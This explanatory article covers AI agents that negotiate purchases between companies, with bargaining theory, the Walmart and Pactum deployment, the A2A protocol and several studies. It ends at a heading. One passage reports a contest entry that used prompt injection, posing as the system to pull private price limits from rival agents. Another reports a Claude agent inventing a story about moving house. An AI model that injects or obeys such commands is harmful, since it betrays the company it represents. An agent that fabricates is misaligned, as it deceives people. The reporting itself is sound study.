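# Negotiation between companies' AI agents: collusion, stop conditions and the dignity of the people affected

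## Companies that negotiate through AI agents

Large companies buy from thousands of suppliers, and their purchasing staff have time to bargain with only some of them. In the early 2020s a few companies began to hand part of this work to software that makes offers, answers counteroffers and sometimes closes the deal without a person's approval. That software negotiated with human salespeople. Developers are now building systems in which the supplier also uses an AI agent, and the two agents settle price, delivery and payment terms.

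A principal is the company or person for whom an agent negotiates. The principal pays the price and is bound by the contract. A delegated agent is an AI system that may make offers, and sometimes binding commitments, for a principal. From one company's point of view, the other company's delegated agent is the partner agent, which works for the other side even when its messages sound friendly. The mandate is the set of goals, limits and permissions that a principal gives its own agent, such as what to buy, the maximum price and which clauses to trade away.

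### From instruction to signed order

A retailer that needs packaging is a realistic first example. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that most companies begin with simple, repeatable purchases such as packaging or raw materials.

Before any offer goes out, the retailer's staff write a mandate for the agent. It may pay at most $100 per unit (say, a pallet of folded boxes), needs delivery within three weeks, and may offer faster payment in return for a lower price. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which draws on research up to 2023, describes the same preparation at real companies. Managers and buyers decide in advance which concessions they would trade, such as early payment for a discount, or a 60-day notice period in place of a right to cancel at will. The mandate also has to cover what happens when an offer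 falls outside its limits. Pactum, which sells negotiation software, advertises a service in *Capture savings* where the customer sets rules and thresholds before launch, and anything outside them goes to the customer's own team. Escalation means handing a decision from the agent to a named person with the authority to make it.

The supplier has written its own mandate, with a floor of $80 per unit. The retailer's agent asks for a quote, and the supplier's agent answers with $98. The retailer's agent offers $84. Two rounds later, the supplier's agent proposes $91 if the retailer pays within 15 days. The retailer's agent accepts because both the price and the payment date are within the limits of its mandate. The supplier reserves the stock, and the retailer's purchasing system issues the order. Some mandates require a manager to sign before the order goes out, while others let the agent complete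 the deal on its own.

### The bargaining zone and the people outside it

A party's reservation price is the worst price it should accept, because at any worse price its best alternative is better. The retailer's is $100 if another supplier would deliver equivalent boxes for that much. The supplier's is $80 if another customer would pay that much for the same production capacity. The range between the two, $80 to $100, is the bargaining zone, and any price strictly inside it leaves both companies better off than no deal.

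The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates for the parties, compared with no deal. At a price *p* the retailer gains 100 − *p* and the supplier gains *p* − 80. The two gains add up to $20 per unit whatever *p* is, so the price only divides the surplus. At $91, the retailer keeps $9 and the supplier $11. Other terms can enlarge the surplus. If early payment is worth $3 per unit to a supplier short of cash and costs the retailer $1, adding it to the deal creates another $2. If the supplier's floor were $105, there would be no bargaining zone, and the right outcome would be for both agents to walk away.

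Each side usually keeps its limit private, so neither agent knows where the zone ends. The price limit in the mandate is also only an estimate of the true reservation price. If a rival supplier cuts its quote to $88 on the morning of the negotiation, the retailer should refuse to pay more than $88, but its agent is still allowed to pay $100.

The $20 total includes only the two companies' gains. A stakeholder is anyone the deal affects, including people whom neither agent represents. Here, that includes the workers who make the boxes, the mill and the haulier that the supplier hires as subcontractors, and the retailer's customers, who may pay a lower price or get a box that splits open. A supplier that agrees to $82 has to find the money somewhere, perhaps in its own margin, longer shifts or a lower rate for the haulier. Companies know that suppliers pass price pressure on to their subcontractors.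 MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the Danish shipping group Maersk keeps one kind of automated price request open for several days so that suppliers have time to obtain further discounts from their own subsuppliers.

### Human suppliers, partner agents and competitors

The risks depend on whether the other company negotiates through a person or an agent. A human supplier can object, call someone or decline, though a small supplier may not feel free to do so with a very large customer. When both companies use agents, it may be that no one reads the exchange until the order has been placed, and there is no person on the other side whose common sense could catch an agent's mistake.

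Agents of competing companies can also meet in one market. Two packaging makers may each send an agent to bid for the retailer's order, or two retailers' agents may buy from the same supplier. These agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, since each can react to the other's prices. Unlike a retailer and its supplier, two rival packaging makers are not supposed to agree on price. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a case that involves both relationships, in which an airline's agent seeks rooms for stranded passengers and bargains with three competing hotels, none of which may see the others' offers.

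### Walmart, Pactum and other buyers

Walmart is the best-documented case of a company using AI agents to negotiate with human suppliers. It has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, November 2022), around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than they could gain. Walmart bought its software from Pactum. Fortune (2021) reports that Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand got the idea from a negotiation course at Harvard.

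The pilot ran for three months at Walmart Canada and covered goods and services that Walmart does not resell, such as shopping carts, store equipment and fleet services. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which quotes the results, reports that 89 suppliers and five buyers took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the roughly 100 invited suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. It then expanded the programme to transport rates and some goods for resale, and by the time of the article the agreement rate was 68%.

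Later savings figures are higher and hard to compare. In April 2023 Walmart said it saved 3% on average, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech account of a Bloomberg story. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that Pactum gave the same figure and said its software had negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers simultaneously. MIT Sloan Management Review reports average savings of 7% to 10% for the chatbot. It also reports gains of 5% or more on over $7 billion of spending at Walmart International, but that total covers automated negotiation generally, including electronic auctions in which suppliers bid against each other, and the chatbot's share is unclear.

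None of these numbers comes from an independent audit. Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, is a co-author of the Harvard Business Review article; the 3% comes from the buyer and its vendor; and the higher range comes from academics who studied companies already committed to the technology. Many of these suppliers had also never bargained with Walmart before, so a saving of a few per cent shows that some negotiation is better than none, but not that the software bargains better than an experienced buyer.

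In return, suppliers got better termination conditions, earlier payment or a chance to sell more. In follow-up surveys cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. However, a teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management describes difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships when Walmart and Maersk piloted the technology.

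The Walmart results carry over only partly to newer agents, because Walmart's chatbot followed programmed rules. The buyer set the permitted trade-offs and then left the negotiation to the chatbot, which presented alternatives to a human at the supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes of such tools deterministic, meaning that the rules leave no room for surprises. An agent built on a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, can compose offers and arguments that nobody wrote in advance, so its failures may be quite different.

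Companies give their negotiating agents different degrees of autonomy. Revilla and Saenz distinguish three kinds of system. Assisted systems draft and advise but send nothing to the other side. Semi-autonomous systems can adjust prices or accept clauses within set limits, while people make the critical decisions. Fully autonomous systems run the negotiation from start to finish within guardrails. Walmart's agent settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

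*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), published in July by the trade outlet PYMNTS, describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms, though governance has not kept up. In a press release that May, the vendor Pactum (2026) claimed more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users but did not list them. According to Pactum (2026), an agent it launched in March checks each purchase request against preferred suppliers and approved price lists before activating the agents that negotiate.

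Retailers' adoption of AI negotiation is more uneven than technology vendors' announcements suggest. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) found that chains are only beginning to let software make deals, and that some of the technology companies are at an early stage of working with US retailers. Guitar Center, one of the chains interviewed, sees opportunities in AI but still communicates with suppliers through conventional purchase orders and shipping notices.

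### Agents on both sides

There is much less evidence on agents that bargain with each other on behalf of two companies. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), written in September by a developer at the IT services firm Cognizant, says that agents which complete transactions "are not practical yet", not least because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. It proposes that ordinary program code, rather than the language models, receive each side's private limit and work out whether a deal is possible. Two months later, Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) demonstrated this method with a consumer's agent and a hotel's agent. Cognizant has a product to promote and would benefit from claiming more progress, which makes its admission easier to believe. PYMNTS (2026) likewise wrote in September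 that buyer and supplier agents "may eventually" negotiate payment dates and discounts.

Research on negotiation between AI agents has gone further than commercial use. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by 278 participants. The agents bargained over furniture, a rental contract and a job contract, and the results did not bind any company. In Anthropic's Project Deal, summarised in Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), agents traded real goods, but for employees inside one company. Vaccaro and colleagues do mention agents that have begun to negotiate legal contracts with each other. There are no published results from two companies that regularly let their agents agree on prices with each other, comparable to Walmart's results for its chatbot that negotiates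 with humans.

What has arrived is plumbing. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. Google announced it in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, that June. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, sets out the steps, which fit the packaging order well:

- The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that gives the agent's address, its skills (for instance, quoting for boxes) and the way to log in.
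- The retailer's agent reads the card, authenticates itself and sends a message with its request.
- The supplier's agent replies directly or opens a task, a piece of work with its own identifier and a status such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". A counteroffer can sit in "input required" until the retailer's agent answers.
- The result, such as a finished order document, comes back as an artifact.

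Throughout the negotiation, neither agent can see the other's memory, tools or reasoning. The retailer's agent receives only messages and statuses from the supplier's agent, so the $80 floor stays hidden unless the supplier's agent reveals it.

The A2A specification does not define negotiation as such, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out. It also leaves commercial terms, organisational authority and the keeping of evidence to whoever builds the application. Eberhardt and Habiba explain why this matters. Suppose the retailer's compliance software approves an offer of boxes made from certified board at $91. The supplier's agent then revises the offer to $88 with a different board, and the retailer's agent accepts. The logs contain a successful check and a valid acceptance, but they may not connect the check to the accepted terms or prove that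 the agent had authority to accept them.

The protocol's largest gap concerns authority. It has a status that pauses a task until somebody grants authorisation, and a chain of paused tasks can reach a person. But the current draft, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), does not define the scope, validity or revocation of that authorisation. Kang and Diponegoro found in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) that version 1.0.1 has no rule for when a decision must go to a human and no tamper-evident log. Companies can add both themselves. A separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, supplies proofs of delegated authorisation for payments. Contract law determines whether a company must honour a deal that its agent had no permission to make.

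Adoption figures for A2A, like savings figures, need careful reading. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. But an organisation can support A2A without using it, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. Companies that do use it may not be negotiating through it. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes a working installation whose agents answer questions about company data. Her team had to improvise a way to tell the remote agent which person was asking, and it worked because Eon controlled both ends of the connection, whereas a retailer and its packaging supplier would each control only one.

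## How two agents reach an agreement

When an offer arrives, a negotiating agent works out what it is worth to its principal and what counteroffer it would make. If the offer is at least as good for its principal as the counteroffer, the agent accepts. Otherwise it sends the counteroffer and waits for a reply. Computer scientists wrote agents that ran this loop in the 1990s, and by then economists had worked out how perfectly rational bargainers should behave in it. Language-model agents run the same loop, but nobody programs their concessions step by step, so researchers have to test how closely they follow the theory.

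### Putting a value on an offer

To compare offers, an agent has to turn all their terms into one number. The formula for doing so is a utility function. For the packaging order, suppose that the limits of $100 and $80 apply to delivery in three weeks and payment 45 days later. Let *p* be the price per unit, *w* the number of weeks by which the boxes arrive early, and *m* the number of months by which the retailer pays early. Each week of earlier delivery saves the retailer $2 per unit, because it can keep less spare stock, and costs the supplier $1 in overtime. Each month of earlier payment costs the retailer $1 and is worth $3 to the supplier, as before. In dollars per unit, the two utility functions are:

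- Retailer's gain = (100 − *p*) + 2*w* − *m*
- Supplier's gain = (*p* − 80) − *w* + 3*m*

They add up to 20 + *w* + 2*m*. The price cancels out again. Early delivery and early payment both increase the surplus.

| Terms | Retailer's gain | Supplier's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $91, delivery in 3 weeks, payment after 45 days | $9 | $11 | $20 |
| $89, delivery in 3 weeks, payment after 15 days | $10 | $12 | $22 |
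| $90.50, delivery in 2 weeks, payment after 15 days | $10.50 | $12.50 | $23 |

Both companies do better in each row than in the row above it. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, where each side gives way on terms that matter little to it but a lot to the other side.

The deal in the opening example, $91 with payment within 15 days, looks worse by this measure. Early payment reduces the retailer's gain by $1 to $8, while the supplier gets $14. The agent stayed within its mandate, but the mandate only set a limit for each term. To bargain well over several terms, the agent also needs the retailer's staff to tell it how much of one term is worth giving up for another.

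The retailer's agent does not have the supplier's figures, but it can learn something about them by offering two packages that are worth the same to the retailer: $91 on the usual terms, or $90 paid a month early. If the supplier's agent picks the second, early payment must be worth more than $1 to the supplier.

### How fast to concede

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, gave agents a range of tactics for making first offers, judging proposals and sending counteroffers. Some tactics depend on the time left, some on a resource that is running out, and some on how the other side behaves, for example by matching its concessions. The time-dependent rule is the simplest. For a buyer's price offer in round *t*, with a deadline at round *T*, a simplified version is:

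offer = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

The offer starts at the opening price and reaches the agent's limit at the deadline. The exponent, 1/β, determines when the agent concedes. At β = 1, it concedes in equal steps. If β is below 1, it hardly moves until the deadline is close. Researchers call such an agent a Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for refusing to move from his first offer. If β is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early and is called a conceder.

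Suppose the retailer's agent opens at $84, may go up to $100 and has ten rounds. In round 5 it offers $92 with β = 1, but only $84.50 with β = 0.2 and almost $98 with β = 5.

The supplier's agent can use the same rule in the other direction, from $98 down to $80. If both agents concede in equal steps, their offers meet shortly after round 4, at about $90.60. If the retailer's agent switches to β = 0.2 and the supplier's does not, they meet between rounds 6 and 7 at about $86. The retailer gains from holding out, which gives the supplier's agent a reason to hold out as well. If both use β = 0.2, they again meet at about $90.60, but only after more than eight rounds. Whether a company benefits when its agent holds out therefore depends on what the other agent does and how much the delay costs.

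### What patience is worth

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining in which two parties take turns making offers, with no deadline, and any gain loses value with each round that passes. A discount factor measures this loss. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of $10 in the next round is worth $9 now. Both parties know each other's limits and discount factors.

To find the price, start with what each agent could get by waiting. On its turn, the retailer's agent should offer just enough that the supplier's agent gains nothing by refusing and naming its own price a round later. The supplier's agent should reason in the same way on its turn. If *r* is the price that the retailer's agent proposes and *s* the price that the supplier's agent proposes, then with discount factors of 0.9 each:

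- *r* − 80 = 0.9 × (*s* − 80)
- 100 − *s* = 0.9 × (100 − *r*)

The solution is *r* = $89.47 and *s* = $90.53. If the retailer's agent goes first, it proposes $89.47 and the supplier's agent accepts at once. More generally, the party that makes the first offer gets this share of the surplus:

(1 − other party's factor) / (1 − own factor × other party's factor)

In this example, the retailer's share is 0.1/0.19, or 52.6% of the $20, which is $10.53. If the supplier's factor is 0.8, perhaps because it urgently needs the order, the retailer's share rises to 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%, and the price falls to $85.71. Neither company's costs have changed, and the supplier accepts less only because waiting would hurt it more.

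Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so one round of delay may barely reduce the value of a deal. With factors of 0.99 each, the price is $89.95 and going first hardly matters. But relative patience still matters. If the supplier's factor is 0.98 and the retailer's is 0.99, the price is $86.58. Speeding up the negotiation doesn't by itself protect the less patient party.

In Rubinstein's model the agents agree immediately, since each can work out what the other would accept. Real agents usually can't.

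### When private limits block a deal

Suppose the retailer's agent can make one final offer and knows only that the supplier's floor is equally likely to lie anywhere between $80 and $100. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves the retailer less, and an offer of $90 has the highest expected gain. That offer fails half the time, when the floor is above $90. Both companies then lose a deal that would have made them better off, even though neither agent has made a mistake.

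Allowing more rounds has limited benefit, because a supplier's agent that expects a better offer after a refusal will turn down some prices above its floor. If the agents asked each other for their limits, the retailer's agent would have a reason to understate its maximum price and the supplier's agent would have a reason to overstate its minimum.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure solves this problem in general. When each side's limit is private and neither can be sure that a bargaining zone exists, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through, as long as both sides take part voluntarily, pursue their own interests and receive no outside subsidy. To give both sides a reason to be honest about their limits, a procedure would in effect have to give each of them the whole surplus, which is more than the deal produces. If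 the two limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $100, even the best procedure completes a deal only when the retailer's limit is at least $5 above the supplier's floor.

The theorem also applies to Cognizant's proposed arbiter program. The arbiter would keep both companies' limits secret, but each company would still have a reason to misstate its own. The obstacle disappears only if both sides already know that a deal is possible, because they can then fix a price in advance that suits every possible pair of limits.

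### Language models, people and a Bayesian agent

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and academia, tested how different bargainers cope with private information. They put 216 people into groups of three and gave each player ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other colour. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and could receive their gains in cash.

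The researchers then ran the same games with groups of language-model agents (either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each value the other players might have, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, and rules out values that don't fit the replies it receives. The $90 offer above comes from the same kind of calculation. If the supplier refused and another round were possible, the agent would rule out every floor below $90 and try $95.

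To compare the groups, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that the players could have reached without leaving anyone worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of that gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across the games.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about one chip for each chip they wanted. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have left them with a loss. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. GPT-4o agents also committed chips early and then lacked them when better trades came up. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused.

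Generosity does little harm to a group in which everyone is generous, but a retailer whose generous agent bargains with a supplier's tougher agent could lose most of its share. The study doesn't show how much it would lose, because the researchers never put different types of player in the same game. The language models were also from 2024, and the players could not send messages. The Bayesian agent had a considerable advantage because the researchers programmed it for this game and gave it the true range of values, whereas a retailer rarely knows its supplier's costs that well.

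### The supply-chain study

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in a game closer to the packaging order. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two agents bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agents' prompts included all the profit formulas and discount factors, along with an instruction to refuse any contract that would lose money.

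The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs in response to the other side's moves. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then ask for less. When the seller moves first, it should therefore make an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, and a low-demand buyer should reply with a smaller order in round 2. When the buyer moves first, the two sides should agree immediately.

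The study ran 9,840 negotiations in total. These are the results for the 2,160 in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself:

| | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after discounting for delay | Contracts worse than no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
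| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The last column, the most worrying for a company that wants to use a cheap model, counts contracts that gave at least one party a negative expected profit, although the prompts told both agents to refuse them. GPT-4o-mini reached such contracts in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Both are older models that do not reason step by step before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can, and its rate was 2.9%. In about four-fifths of the bad contracts, the buyer had promised to pay more than it could expect to earn. Ordinary program code can check for that before an agent accepts.

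The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because every negotiation in this game had a profitable deal available. An agent that always accepted a reasonable offer would score well. If the packaging supplier's floor were $105, no deal would be profitable for both companies, and agreement in 99% of negotiations would mean that at least one of them was almost always accepting a loss. The study shows that good models can find a deal when one exists, but it provides little evidence about whether they would walk away when none does.

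Discounting for delay removes about a third of the surplus because the experiment used discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, and in practice a round between two agents takes seconds. The loss would matter more for a company whose manager has to approve every counteroffer.

Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between high and low demand. That quantity suits neither type of buyer and doesn't help reveal which type the seller is facing.

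Language models also split the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. In theory, a buyer much less patient than the seller should have received about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%, while a much more patient buyer should have received about 91% and got 71%. An agent with a strong bargaining position may therefore fail to use it. In the packaging example, a similar tendency would move the impatient supplier's price from $85.71 back towards $90.

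Patience still influenced the split more than anything else Liang and Xu varied within these self-play games. They attribute 90% of the explained variation to patience and only 8% to the model's capability, but all the factors together explained just 15% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. The split also depended on the provider. With the same model on both sides, buyers kept about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Pairing unequal models shifted the split further.

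The discount factor that a company writes into its agent's prompt need not match what delay costs the company. A retailer in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as though there were no rush. Liang and Xu treat the discount factor as a useful setting for companies to adjust. But in their experiment, both agents received both discount factors as facts. A real supplier's agent would have no reason to trust the discount factor that the retailer claims, so the benefit may be much smaller outside the experiment.

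Conversation affected the split too. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the split shifted in favour of sellers for Google's mid-tier and flagship models.

### The negotiation competition

Vaccaro and colleagues studied what agents say to each other by keeping the model constant and varying the instructions. Every agent in their competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model with the most loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study. Participants first practised with the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a table. Participants then received feedback and could rewrite their instructions. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role, so no agent could win by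 facing weaker opponents.

The organisers scored each agent on what it gained for itself, what both sides gained together, the impression it left on its counterpart and the number of messages it needed. They measured the impression by having the counterpart agent fill in a questionnaire that researchers normally give to people. In a separate check on transcripts of negotiations involving people, a language model's ratings correlated moderately with the people's own (r = 0.58).

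Deals were much less common than in the supply-chain study. The average agent reached agreement in 75% of negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over the job and 63% over the rental contract. The furniture buyers and sellers had a stated alternative elsewhere, the instructions reminded agents that they could walk away, and some participants had told their agents to be tough. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini, so near-universal agreement isn't a fixed trait of the model.

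Vaccaro and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 rate every set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers checked a sample.

Warm agents reached more deals and left better impressions. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more joint value. They did better because fewer of their negotiations broke down. When negotiations did end in a deal, warm agents claimed less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. A retailer with several other suppliers might reasonably prefer a dominant agent and accept some failed negotiations, while one that urgently needs boxes has more to gain from a warm agent.

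MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the pattern. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness, and many of its counterparts walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned to get the best possible terms. It did well on its own gains, joint gains and the impression it left.

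These results are correlations. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Participants who entered both rounds seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round, since on average they made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. Many small suppliers of large retailers are in this position.

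Careful preparation worked well. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to analyse its role, rank the issues and set a walk-away point before each negotiation. Negotiation teachers have recommended this for decades, but few human buyers could prepare this way for nearly 400 negotiations in a row.

Another entry, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. It manipulated other agents by disguising a request for private information as an instruction from the system that ran the negotiation, and they revealed the offers they were prepared to make. This is a form of prompt injection, in which one party hides commands in text that another party's language model will read. In the packaging negotiation, if the supplier's agent disclosed its $80 floor, the retailer's agent could refuse anything above $81 and keep $19 of the $20 surplus.

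Other agents' ratings put "Inject+Voss" in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. That lowered its overall score but did not lose it any business, because every encounter in the competition was a one-off. A retailer that orders boxes from the same supplier every month would have more to lose once the supplier read the logs.

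## How an agent can fail the company it represents

An agent can fail its company by accepting a worse price than it could have negotiated. Suppose a retailer's agent has a limit of $100 per unit for boxes and buys them at $95. If a better agent would have got the same boxes for $88, the retailer has lost $7 per unit. Its records don't show this loss, and the purchasing system may even record a saving of $5 per unit. Other failures leave clearer evidence. An agent may agree to a price beyond its limit, reveal that limit to the supplier's agent, or give up part of its assignment to end a dispute.

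### Losing without noticing

The most direct evidence of unnoticed losses comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the workplace chat platform Slack without asking the employees to approve anything.

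Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items. Afterwards, participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

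In the two mixed runs, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, the weaker model. Forty-four items sold in both runs, once through each model, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A second estimate, which uses all four runs and accounts for the models on both sides, is that an Opus agent earned a seller $2.68 more per item and saved a buyer $2.45. The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its principal 12% to 13% of that price in either role. The second estimate may be a little high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good trading partners.

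Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A sample that small is compatible with an even split, but also with a fair number of people noticing the disadvantage.

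These participants had also seen the results of all four runs side by side. A retailer normally sees only the deal its agent made. To find out what a different model would have achieved, the retailer would have to run a test like Anthropic's, such as randomly assigning similar orders to different models and comparing the prices.

The participants' instructions mattered less than the model. Some asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to open with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. Instructions did make a difference in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, where dominant agents claimed more in the deals they closed. The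 two results need not conflict, because the competition was large enough to detect small effects, whereas Project Deal had 69 people who each chose their own style.

Anthropic describes Project Deal as a pilot with self-selected participants, in a market it did not make especially competitive. The traders were colleagues selling each other cheap household goods, and the two models came from opposite ends of one developer's range. A retailer has good reason to expect that a much weaker agent will get worse prices, but not that the gap will be 12%. Some of the agents' mistakes had little to do with bargaining strength. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another made up a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

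### Choosing an agent is also a game

Whether a company gains by buying the strongest model available, as Project Deal seems to recommend, depends on what the model costs and on what the other company chooses. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice as a game that companies play before their agents meet. Each company picks a model, instructions and tools, and its payoff depends on both companies' picks.

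In their example, two companies negotiate a contract. The first chooses between a costly model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the surplus. The tool does too, but it also shifts bargaining power to the second company. Each cell shows the first company's payoff and then the second's, after the cost of the agents:

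| Second company's choice | First company: costly model | First company: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Costly model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Costly model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In every row, the first company does better with the cheap model, because it would pay the whole cost of a better one and keep only part of the extra surplus. In both columns, the second company does best with the cheap model and the tool. So each company earns 3.90. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own. But each would earn more if both used the costly model without the tool.

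Madmon and Tennenholtz made up these payoffs to illustrate the argument, and the first company would gain only 0.01 from the better outcome. One remedy is for the platform that hosts the negotiation to ban the tool. That would raise the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lower the second company's from 3.90 to 3.85, so the second company would have no reason to agree to the ban unless the first compensated it.

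The paper then repeats the analysis with data on 13 language models that bargained against each other. Without intervention, the company that makes the first offer would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the platform recommended pairs of models and paid companies to follow its advice, the total gain would rise by about 30%, and the payments would cost about 10% of the original total. Limiting both companies to Google's Gemini models would raise the total by 11%, but only if the platform also removed one outdated Gemini model. With that model available, the companies could settle into a worse equilibrium than they had without any restriction.

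Companies no longer choose among these models, so the percentages have little practical use. The argument still affects how a retailer should test an agent, because a ranking of models by average performance doesn't show which one does best against the agents its suppliers use.

### Breaking the mandate

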